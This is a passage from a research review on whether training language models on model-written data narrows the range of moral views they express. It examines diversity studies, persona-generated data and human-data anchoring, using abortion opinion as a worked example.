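This correction is little reassurance about minority views, because rare answers are the most likely to be lost in another round of training. Many of the rare images also came from answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 37 images in the newer models' answers, 26 appeared only in answers that gave more than one. If moral answers followed this pattern, a model would mention uncommon views when surveying opinion but almost never endorse them.

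Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be far more alike than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. As a stricter baseline, the researchers measured the similarity of answers to the same request that gave different ideas. They identified different ideas by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the text.

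| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |

The figures for all pairs come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high. Even by the stricter standard, the original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Some of the effect therefore remains, but it is much smaller than it appeared in the first comparison.

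Neither team had a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so 80% of the time may be copying human habits faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Developers who pay for human-written training data could have the same problem.

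Researchers can also compare a model's answers with human text on the same subject. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, define narrowing relative to the available training data. Their example is a model that writes only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. The same comparison would suit moral questions, because it separates opinions that were rare in the source text from opinions that the model made rarer.

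Embedding similarity is a poor way to detect the loss of a small minority view. Suppose two answers that agree about abortion have a similarity of 0.85 and two that disagree have a similarity of 0.70. If 5% of a model's answers condemn abortion, only 9.5% of pairs disagree, and the average similarity is 0.836. If the model stopped condemning abortion entirely, the average would rise to 0.85, and a slight shift in writing style could easily hide that change.

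Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to address the problem in training, partly because the alternative sampling method had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery. All five generally raised diversity as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified.

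### Twenty-seven models over three years

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on change over time. The researchers tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. The topics included nuclear weapons, pornography and free speech, as well as events and public figures from 12 countries.

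Llama 3.1 70B split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims. Another model grouped claims that implied each other, so two phrasings of one fact counted once. Wright and colleagues then calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure ecologists use to count species. It is e raised to the entropy of the groups' shares, using natural logarithms, and it equals the number of equally common claims that would produce the same entropy. A model that scores 2,000 is therefore twice as diverse as one that scores 1,000.

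Sample size complicates the comparison, because a few thousand claims may cover everything a repetitive model would produce but only a small part of what a varied one would. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's full range its sample covered, then discarded claims at random until every sample had the same coverage.

Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the idea that models are already steadily collapsing.

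Every model was still less diverse than a web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison, saying GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger than 16%, because the search results covered less of their full range than the models' samples did of theirs.

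A newer model can improve on its predecessor and still give a narrow range of answers on some tests. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that frontier models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

Two of the Copenhagen findings suggest that a model's age is only part of the explanation. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 points lower. Giving models web pages to draw on added about 657 points to an average of 940. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Another possibility is that small models score higher because they make more false claims, which the method counts the same as true ones.

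The study also measures moral views only indirectly. A newer model might state many more facts about abortion law and still always conclude that abortion is acceptable. The score barely changes when a single rare claim disappears. If the lost claim had made up 0.1% of GPT-5's output on a topic, a score of 2,621 would fall by about 0.1. And because the researchers scored each model separately, the models could become more alike even if every model's diversity rose.

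For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English pages significantly more than the local ones for five of eight countries, and no country showed the reverse. A moral tradition that people describe mainly in their own language could therefore be missing from English answers even as overall diversity rises.

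### Feedback through users

Models can also learn from people whose opinions earlier models have influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop entrenches users' existing beliefs until alternatives disappear. It supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each person makes a noisy observation and tells the language model what they now believe. The language model combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. It weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the language model's confidence by λ₂.

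People treat the report as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they said earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. The language model then learns from their inflated confidence. One unit of confidence held by everyone returns after a full loop as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number exceeds 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while evidence from new observations grows only steadily, and early errors become permanent. With 100 people, this happens when the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust the report less as the group grows, so a large population doesn't guarantee lock-in.

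The model explains how a group could become confident in a falsehood, but it is less helpful on moral disagreement. Everyone in it is estimating the same number, so they come to agree, on the truth below the threshold and on an error above it. The model doesn't include lasting disagreement like that of a Swedish public in which 5% go on condemning abortion because they hold different values.

In the simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum, and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged near one end of the scale. The result held across eight runs. But the same small model played every part, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the agents may have followed instructions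 or drifted towards the model's own leanings. The researchers did not retrain any model between rounds.

The real conversations came from WildChat, which covers 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned and selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches, and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts.

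They then tested whether diversity fell over time and whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Gradual changes in who used the site would not easily explain a sudden change of slope on the date of a switch. The table gives the results for moral, political and religious concepts on the main measure.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Fell |
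| Trend among GPT-3.5 Turbo users | Rose |
| Slope after each of three version switches | Turned downward each time |
| Effect of switches on the same heavy users | Downward, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

Qiu and colleagues call this partial support. The overall trend went in opposite directions for the two model families, and only two of six measures showed a significant fall after the last GPT-3.5 switch. In the analysis of heavy users, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were significant. The researchers say they don't know why diversity dropped after the switches, and that other events at the same time could have contributed.

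The link to lost opinions is weaker still, because diversity of concepts measures what people write about, not which side they take. People who argue for and against abortion mention many of the same concepts, so a moral view could vanish without affecting the measure. A new version might also change what people ask for by being better at some tasks or refusing more requests. This would produce a change at the switch even if the developer had used no data from earlier users. The researchers recommend randomised experiments, which could separate these explanations.

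### What trends across releases can show

The Copenhagen results make it hard to argue that synthetic data already outweighs every other influence in training, at least for factual claims, but self-training could still be reducing diversity. If better pretraining data added 300 points to a new model's diversity score and self-training removed 100, the published score would rise by 200 and nobody outside the company could see the loss. A falling score would be just as ambiguous, because the developer might have caused it by making the model larger, changing the reward model or asking for shorter answers.

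Similarity between companies' models is even weaker evidence of self-training. Suppose several companies start with models whose answers on abortion divide 75/20/5, as the Swedish answers do, and each company trains its model only on random samples of that model's own output. At the start, two answers drawn from different models match 60.5% of the time. After enough rounds, each model gives only one answer, but because the models drift independently, the chance that two of them give the same answer is still 60.5%. Sampling noise alone therefore makes each model repetitive without making different companies' models more alike on average.

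Strong agreement between different companies' models instead suggests shared influences. Self-training could strengthen a bias the models all have, but the agreement alone doesn't show how much self-training contributed.

Comparisons between generations are also unreliable when the models differ in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 90.2% of answers from the older collection and 80.5% from the newer one. This drop may not reflect progress, because the older collection consisted of open models and the newer one of models from three companies, the requests were worded slightly differently, and a third of the newer models often listed several metaphors.

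A more informative study would ask every release in a model family the same moral questions, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and report the share of answers expressing each view. Researchers would also need to know how much of each release's training data was written by a model, which is possible with openly documented families such as Olmo. If minority views shrank most in the releases with the most self-generated data, that would be evidence that this data contributed to the loss, but only a controlled comparison with human-written data could rule out other changes between releases as the cause.

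## Tests of synthetic data written from assigned personas

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may answer differently when a developer assigns it a persona, a description of a real or imaginary person to write as. If this works, a view that has almost disappeared from the model's default answers could still appear in the data used to train the next model.

### From a profile to a training set

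Suppose a developer wants 10,000 answers about abortion that reflect Swedish opinion. The developer uses census or survey records to draw a profile, such as a 58-year-old nurse from Gothenburg who attends church. The model then answers as the nurse, or picks which of several answers she would prefer. After repeating this with thousands of profiles, the developer compares the model's answers with those that real Swedes gave in a survey. If the two sets match well enough, the developer trains the next model on the synthetic answers.

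Some developers have a model invent the personas. Invented personas can be very varied, but their proportions don't reflect any real population. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 persona studies, found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed whether their personas were representative.

Sampling from a population gives the right proportions only for the traits the developer samples. The table shows this with invented figures. Both persona sets match the public's mix of age and sex exactly.

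| Group | Share of adults and of each set | People who condemn abortion | Personas who do, Set A | Personas who do, Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 50 | 24% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Men under 50 | 26% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Women 50 and over | 26% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Men 50 and over | 24% | 7% | 0% | 21% |
| Everyone | 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

In Set A, the model gives every persona the most common view in its group, so the minority view disappears. Set B has the right overall share of personas who condemn abortion, but all of them are older men. Matching the personas by region as well would fix neither problem. Matching them by religion might not help either. Pew found that 7% of Swedish Christians condemn abortion, so if the model gave every Christian persona the most common Christian answer, none of them would condemn it.

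### The main persona collections

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe Persona Hub, a collection of 1,015,863,523 personas, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They gave a model web pages and asked it who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. To include people who rarely appear online, they asked who was close to each persona (for a nurse, perhaps a sick child) and repeated this step six times. They then removed personas with nearly identical descriptions.

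This method produces variety but discards information about how common each kind of person is. Two nurses who differ only in their views on abortion might count as duplicates. By the paper's rough figures, the collection has about ten billion tokens, or ten per persona, which is enough to state an occupation and an interest but rarely enough to describe a moral outlook.

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas from US census records of individuals. They added personality scores, used GPT-4 to discard inconsistent profiles, and had it write details such as lifestyle. For 3,868 contentious questions from PRISM, GPT-4 wrote a default answer and then rewrote it to suit a persona. The dataset labels the rewrite as the persona's preferred answer in all 317,200 pairs. When a model playing the persona chose between the two, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

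To check GPT-4's role-playing, Castricato and colleagues had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the participants were also imitating someone else, so they and GPT-4 may have agreed only because they share the same stereotypes.

Researchers later built collections meant to match people's answers as well as their demographics. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a model summarise posts by bloggers, Reddit users and Twitter users into more than 160,000 personas. A model then took a personality test as each persona. The researchers compared the results with those of a million people and kept the 70% of personas whose answers were most under-represented. They then sampled from these, favouring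 personas whose answers closely matched real people's.

Hu and colleagues report that their set of personas matches people better than earlier sets do across seven datasets, including the World Values Survey. When Qwen2.5-72B took the personality test, the distance between its answers and human answers was 0.37 without personas, 0.30 with Persona Hub and 0.26 with Nvidia's Nemotron collection. However, people with the same personality scores can disagree about moral questions such as abortion. They also discarded posts that a model judged harmful, which may have removed some unpopular moral views before the matching began.

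By August 2026, Nvidia's American collection had a million personas, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records with up to 1,290 attributes each, and releases a million of them. The size of a collection doesn't determine which attributes a profile needs. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) sample attributes from published findings about how demographics, attitudes and behaviour are related. If those findings covered abortion, a developer could assign views on it at realistic rates within each group instead of leaving the choice to the model.

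### What training on persona data changes

Ge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 1.07 million maths problems that GPT-4 had written from personas. The model scored 64.9% on a standard maths test, compared with a reported 49.6% for the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned version. The result shows that persona-written data can teach a skill, but the researchers did not measure the range of opinions the trained model expressed.

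They also found that problems written from different personas became more alike when the prompt required them to be about finance and probability. A question about whether abortion is wrong restricts the answer even more, so personas may add less variety to moral answers than to maths problems.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, trained models on political opinions, but used social media posts instead of personas. Llama3-70B selected posts from the conservative platform Truth Social or from left-leaning Reddit forums, then wrote opposing answers on the same subjects. The researchers used DPO to train smaller models to prefer one side. They aimed to move a model towards one ideology, so success would not mean that the model expressed a wider range of views. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiment had the same limitation.

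The effect of persona data also depends on whether the profile stays in the training prompt. In *PERSONA*, the default answer is always the rejected one. If 5% of the rewrites condemn abortion and none of the default answers do, answers condemning abortion are sometimes chosen and never rejected. DPO on the pooled pairs, without the profiles, could make the model condemn abortion far more than 5% of the time. With the profiles included, the model would learn which answer suits which person. That would improve steerable pluralism, but it might not change the answer given to a user who reveals nothing about themselves.

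A useful test would be to train one copy of a model on answers written from assigned personas and another on the same number of answers written without personas, then count the different moral views in each copy's answers when neither is given a persona.

### When the model writes the biography

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when models write more of the profile. They generated about a million personas with six open models, using four levels of detail:

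- age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data
- added facts, such as income and occupation, that the model picked from fixed lists
- added opinions and tastes, such as political affiliation, that the model chose freely
- a free-form biography that the model wrote from the census details

The researchers then had models vote in US presidential elections as these personas. The census-only profiles gave the most realistic results. The more of the profile the model wrote, the further left the vote moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the biographies and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Donald Trump won the actual election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted left too.

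Personas with more model-written detail were also more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and the musical *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the shift is not necessarily an error. Its direction can also vary by model, since Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

The biographies were unusually cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely absent. Such a collection is unlikely to include someone whose view of abortion comes from grief or regret. The model's biases can also affect the data twice, when it invents a persona's opinions and again when it answers as that persona.

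Other researchers favour more detail. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), whose subtitle claims that a more detailed and realistic profile is "all you need", also has a model expand census profiles. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that its detailed personas deviated 17% less from real personality data than other simulated citizens. These claims are about personality, while Li and colleagues measured votes and opinions. Both sides could be right if model-written detail makes a persona's personality more realistic but shifts its politics towards the model's.

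### Portraits by outsiders

A set of personas can include the right number of dissenters and still misrepresent their views. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from four 2023 models with answers from 3,200 Americans across 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. The models answered open questions as members of each group. Some of the people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

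When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models gave many answers that were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. Across six measures and four models, this difference was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, it was significant in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. One GPT-4 persona with impaired vision linked its opinion on immigration to being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

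Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When a text names a group, the writer may well be an outsider. The same problem could affect answers written from the persona of an abortion opponent, if much of what the model learned about abortion opponents came from their critics. A model trained on those answers would condemn abortion at the right rate but give the reasons that critics attribute to opponents.

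The models' answers were also too uniform within each group. When the researchers sorted the answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. With its temperature raised to 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense and still did not match the range of meaning in human answers. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a typical name often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, but helped less for White identities.

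The problem also appears in models released after 2023. *A Tale of Two Identities* found that 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 emphasised race more and used more culturally coded language than human-written personas did. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes about 50 groups and found systematic differences.

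### Profiles taken from real people

One response to these failures is to build profiles from what people have said about themselves. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people*, as evidence that a well-made profile can bring simulated opinions close to real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using interview transcripts instead of demographic labels, but do not test them.

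*Synthia* (2025) tested personas built from social media posts, a cheaper source. They matched survey opinion more closely than personas from Anthology, an earlier method in which a model writes the backstory. Anthology's backstories also often contradicted themselves. These results support the idea that real material improves a profile. However, people who post a lot may differ from those who don't, and a moral tradition with little presence online would still be missing.

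### Conversations between World Values Survey personas

Even an accurate profile helps only if the model follows it. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey. They classified each respondent as high, medium or low on the same two dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression. The personas then held 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, with a summary of each conversation carried into the next.

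Most personas did not express their assigned values even in their first two conversations, and few changed after that. The last column of the table comes from a separate run in which the profiles gave only the values, with no demographic details.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Changed later | Moderate on both dimensions at the end (19.8% assigned) | Expressed assigned values, without demographics |
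|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 39.0% |

The low rate of change does not show that personas expressed their assigned values, because Atif and colleagues measured change relative to the first two conversations. A persona that expressed the wrong values from the start and kept doing so counted as stable. A persuasive speaking style multiplied the odds of failure by between 3.3 and 5.0, so developers who ask personas for convincing arguments could get arguments less faithful to the assigned values.

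The overall mix of values changed too. The share of personas with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3% to 18.4% with GPT-4o and to 39.2% with Gemma. Some rare combinations also became more common. The shift toward traditional and survival values is nearly the opposite of the lean that Zhang and colleagues found in models' default answers. Personas can evidently bring out values that models seldom express by default, but not in the right proportions.

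The topics may explain part of this shift. They included water limits for farmers, unemployment benefits and the retirement age, which can lead to talk of economic security, a survival value. A persona also has little opportunity to express traditional views on religion in a conversation about remote work. The measurement is also uncertain, because the model judge's agreement with two human annotators on 40 conversations was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

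The improvement without demographics fits *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, where lists of values worked better than personas based on age and gender. But this run used only 82 personas, spread evenly across the combinations of values, while the main sample followed the survey's distribution. Since personas with moderate values failed most often, this difference could explain some of the improvement. Simpler assignments may also be easier to follow. In *MatrAIx*, personas showed or correctly withheld an assigned behaviour in 91.5% of 400 trials.

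### Whether personas can restore a lost view

The main objection to persona data is that a model can't write from a view it no longer represents. Ge and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that personas can reach "almost every perspective encapsulated within the LLM".

Arithmetic supports the objection. A view's share in the finished dataset is the average of its shares among the personas, weighted by how often the developer uses each one, so it can't exceed the highest share for any single persona. If the persona that most often leads the model to condemn abortion does so in only 2% of answers, no mix of the personas can raise the dataset's share to 5%.

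Reweighting can correct the proportions, but it does not add new arguments. Suppose only 160 of 160,000 personas condemn abortion. To raise their share of the dataset to 5%, the developer would have to use each of them about 50 times as often as each of the others. All of the dataset's condemnation of abortion would still come from those 160 personas.

The objection is weaker when a model no longer endorses a view but can still represent it, because personas can then return the view to the training data in every round. Suppose 5% of personas have profiles that condemn abortion, no others condemn it, and the model follows those profiles 44% of the time, as GPT-4o did with assigned values. The view would then appear in 2.2% of answers, and reusing the profiles would keep it there as long as the model followed them at the same rate. If training on less varied answers cut that rate by a tenth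 each round, the view's share would fall to 0.8% after ten rounds.

A profile can also supply arguments that the model never learned in training. If an interview records why a woman thinks abortion is wrong, the model can use her reasoning. The objection therefore applies fully to personas that the model invents, but only partly to those that include people's own words, which are a form of human data.

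Researchers could test whether personas restore a missing moral view by training a small model on text that omits one moral tradition's reasoning. They would then ask the model to answer as a member of that tradition, giving it a profile that is either a group label, a model-written biography or an interview with a real member. People from the tradition would judge the answers without knowing which profile produced them. If they recognised the answers as their own only when the model had the interview, the human text in the profile would have restored the view.

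## Tests of keeping human data in the training mix

An interview with an opponent of abortion brings her words into the training data through a persona, but developers can also keep human data in the training set directly. Under accumulation, they add each round's synthetic data to all earlier data, so the original human data stays but makes up a shrinking share of the total. With a human anchor, they include human-written or human-labelled data in every round, here as a fixed fraction of the mix. Under replacement, they keep only the newest synthetic data.

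### Why accumulation limits error

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models from scratch, using a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The first model in each sequence learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it before the next model was trained. Error on held-out stories rose in every configuration when the new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

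Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference. To check, the researchers discarded the old data but let the synthetic dataset grow as large as the accumulated one. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the old data helps beyond making the dataset larger.

A linear regression example shows why keeping old data limits error. Each model learns from its predecessor's predictions plus fresh random noise. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the average squared error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If new data is added to the old, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, and squaring shrinks its contribution to the error to 1/i². The total is the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error stays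 bounded even though, as *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out, the original data is only 1/n of the corpus by the nth generation.

Accumulation also nearly stops the random drift of views. With 100 randomly sampled answers per round, expected diversity halves in about 69 rounds under replacement. Under accumulation, the kth batch multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/(100k²), so it never falls below 99% of its starting level. The original dissenting answers also stay in the pool, so a view missing from one round's sample can return later.

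The experiments give less reason to expect that rare views will survive. The language-model test used TinyStories as its "real" data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the data contained no human text. In another test, the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces. Accumulating data slowed the damage, and the generated faces still varied in gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

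### How much human data is enough

Full accumulation requires more computing power in every round. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses less, in which developers keep all the data but train each model on a random sample of fixed size. Across five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models, error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it typically levelled off.

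If the training sample stays the same size, the share of human data in it still shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose the pool holds 100 batches of 10,000 answers about abortion, and humans wrote only the first batch. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 100 human answers, of which about five would condemn abortion.

Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their proportion by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of real and synthetic data. Taken separately, the number of real examples explained 59% of the variation in error and the proportion explained 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones reduced error. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse.

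All these results concern average error, which hardly changes when a small minority view declines. If a view falls from 5% to 1.4% of answers, the average loss rises by about 0.03 per answer (in natural-log units). Over a 200-token answer, that is 0.00014 per token, while the losses in the Gemma experiment ranged from about 1.1 to 1.4 per token.

Theorists disagree about how much human data prevents collapse, partly because they have different goals:

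- *Model non-collapse* (2025) analyses distributions over separate categories, the closest case to shares of views. It concludes that collapse is entirely avoidable if the chance of drawing a real sample in each batch never shrinks to zero.
- *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies developers who collect fresh human data every round, and derives a minimum weight for that data.
- *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that enough real data prevents collapse, but that keeping later models close to the first one requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data.
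- *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that some damage generally persists unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that a well-known proof shows that keeping a constant fraction of human data in the training mix is sufficient for stability, but not that it is necessary, so collapse isn't inevitable without it.

Whether the optimistic or pessimistic results apply to moral views depends largely on whether developers select among a model's answers. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as data whose distribution differs from that of real data. Selected answers would differ in this way, but random samples from a model that matches public opinion would not, on average. The paper's pessimistic result is therefore a better guide to selection, and the optimistic results are a better guide to random sampling.

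### A view's share under a human anchor

Suppose a fraction h of every round's mix is human data in which 5% of answers condemn abortion. The rest comes from the model, after large-pool selection with a reward gap of 1, which divides the odds of condemnation by e (about 2.72). If p is the view's share in one round, its share in the next is

p′ = 0.05h + (1 − h) · p / (p + e(1 − p)).

With 20% human data, the minority viewpoint's share falls from 5% to 2.5%, 1.8% and 1.5% over the first three rounds, then settles near 1.4%. With 50% human data, the share settles near 3.1%. The table gives the long-run share for different strengths of selection.

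| Human data in each round | Reward gap of 0.1 | Reward gap of 1 | Selection removes every dissenting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

Keeping a constant fraction h of human data in the training mix prevents the view from disappearing, because that data alone always supplies a share of 0.05h. It doesn't restore the view to 5%, although without selection any constant fraction above zero would eventually bring the expected share back to that level.

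A developer could compensate by overrepresenting dissenters in the human data. To keep condemnation of abortion at 5% with a reward gap of 1, about 17% of the human answers would have to condemn it if human data made up 20% of the mix, or 8% if human data made up half. The developer would need to know the reward gap for each view, and correcting the selection itself would be simpler.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach and colleagues study a general version of this mix. They show that a model that starts out matching the human data moves away from it once selection favours some outputs. They also prove a limit on how far it can move, but the proof requires human data to make up more than (K − 1)/K of the mix, where K is the number of candidates a rater chooses from. That is more than half for pairs and more than three-quarters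 for sets of four, so the proof doesn't cover the large pools assumed in the table.

The experiments also show that mixing in real data can preserve variety while still distorting it. On simple two-dimensional data, training only on selected outputs made the model collapse onto the highest-reward region. With half real data, the model remained stable but still put more of its output in high-reward regions. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a mix with two-thirds real images kept the classes roughly even. Few developers could afford that much human data in post-training.

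Accumulating data protects a minority view less than keeping a fixed share of human data, because the human share keeps shrinking. If every round adds an equal batch of selected answers with a reward gap of 1, the view's share of the pool falls from 5% to 1.2% after ten rounds and 0.3% after 100, and continues towards zero. If each batch replaced the earlier data instead, the view's share would reach 0.3% after three rounds. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes no selection, and they list human filtering as future work.

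*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proposes an external verifier, either a person or a better model, as another source of outside information. This makes sense where answers can be checked. But on abortion, a verifier that rejected every answer condemning it would apply the same selection that the human data has to offset.

### How majority votes remove dissent from human data

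The anchor calculation assumes that the human data contains the view at its true share, but developers often collect several ratings of each answer and keep only the majority choice. If 5% of raters would pick an answer that condemns abortion, a majority of three random raters picks it 0.7% of the time and a majority of five 0.1% of the time. With three-rater majority labels as the anchor and a reward gap of 1, the view's long-run share would be about 0.2% with 20% human data and 0.4% with 50%. Most of the loss would come from the majority labeling, before any training on the data.

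*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested different ways of combining ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping and two other qualities. At least two people rated each of the 1,761 distinct prompt–answer pairs, and on average they disagreed about 85% of the time.

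The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers. The table shows the average change from the same models before DPO.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
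| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But keeping every rating also gave the models more data to learn from, with 5,475 ratings compared with at most 1,761 for one rating per pair and about 260 for full consensus.

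Averaging also leaves one rating per pair, yet it worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings. This suggests the benefit came mainly from using everyone's rating, not from keeping the ratings separate. The distinction matters for moral views because averaging two approvals and one condemnation produces mild approval, which none of the three raters expressed. The experiment measured toxicity, so it doesn't show whether any minority view survived.

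### Whose ratings, and how to model them

Ali and colleagues also found that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated answers 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035 points, and training on liberal instead of conservative feedback raised emotional awareness by 0.049 points. Both training effects are smaller than the 0.084-point difference between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority's.

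Raters within each group also disagreed widely about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who balanced a panel by sex, race and politics could therefore still lose a minority view by taking a majority vote within each group.

Another approach is to predict how each person would rate an answer. Ali and colleagues cite *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon and colleagues, as evidence that modelling individual annotators helps recover minority viewpoints that majority voting loses. They also cite work by Davani and colleagues on models that predict individual judgments, and on "soft" labels, which record how raters divided. If one rater in twenty favours condemnation, a soft label records that 5%, which a majority label would omit.

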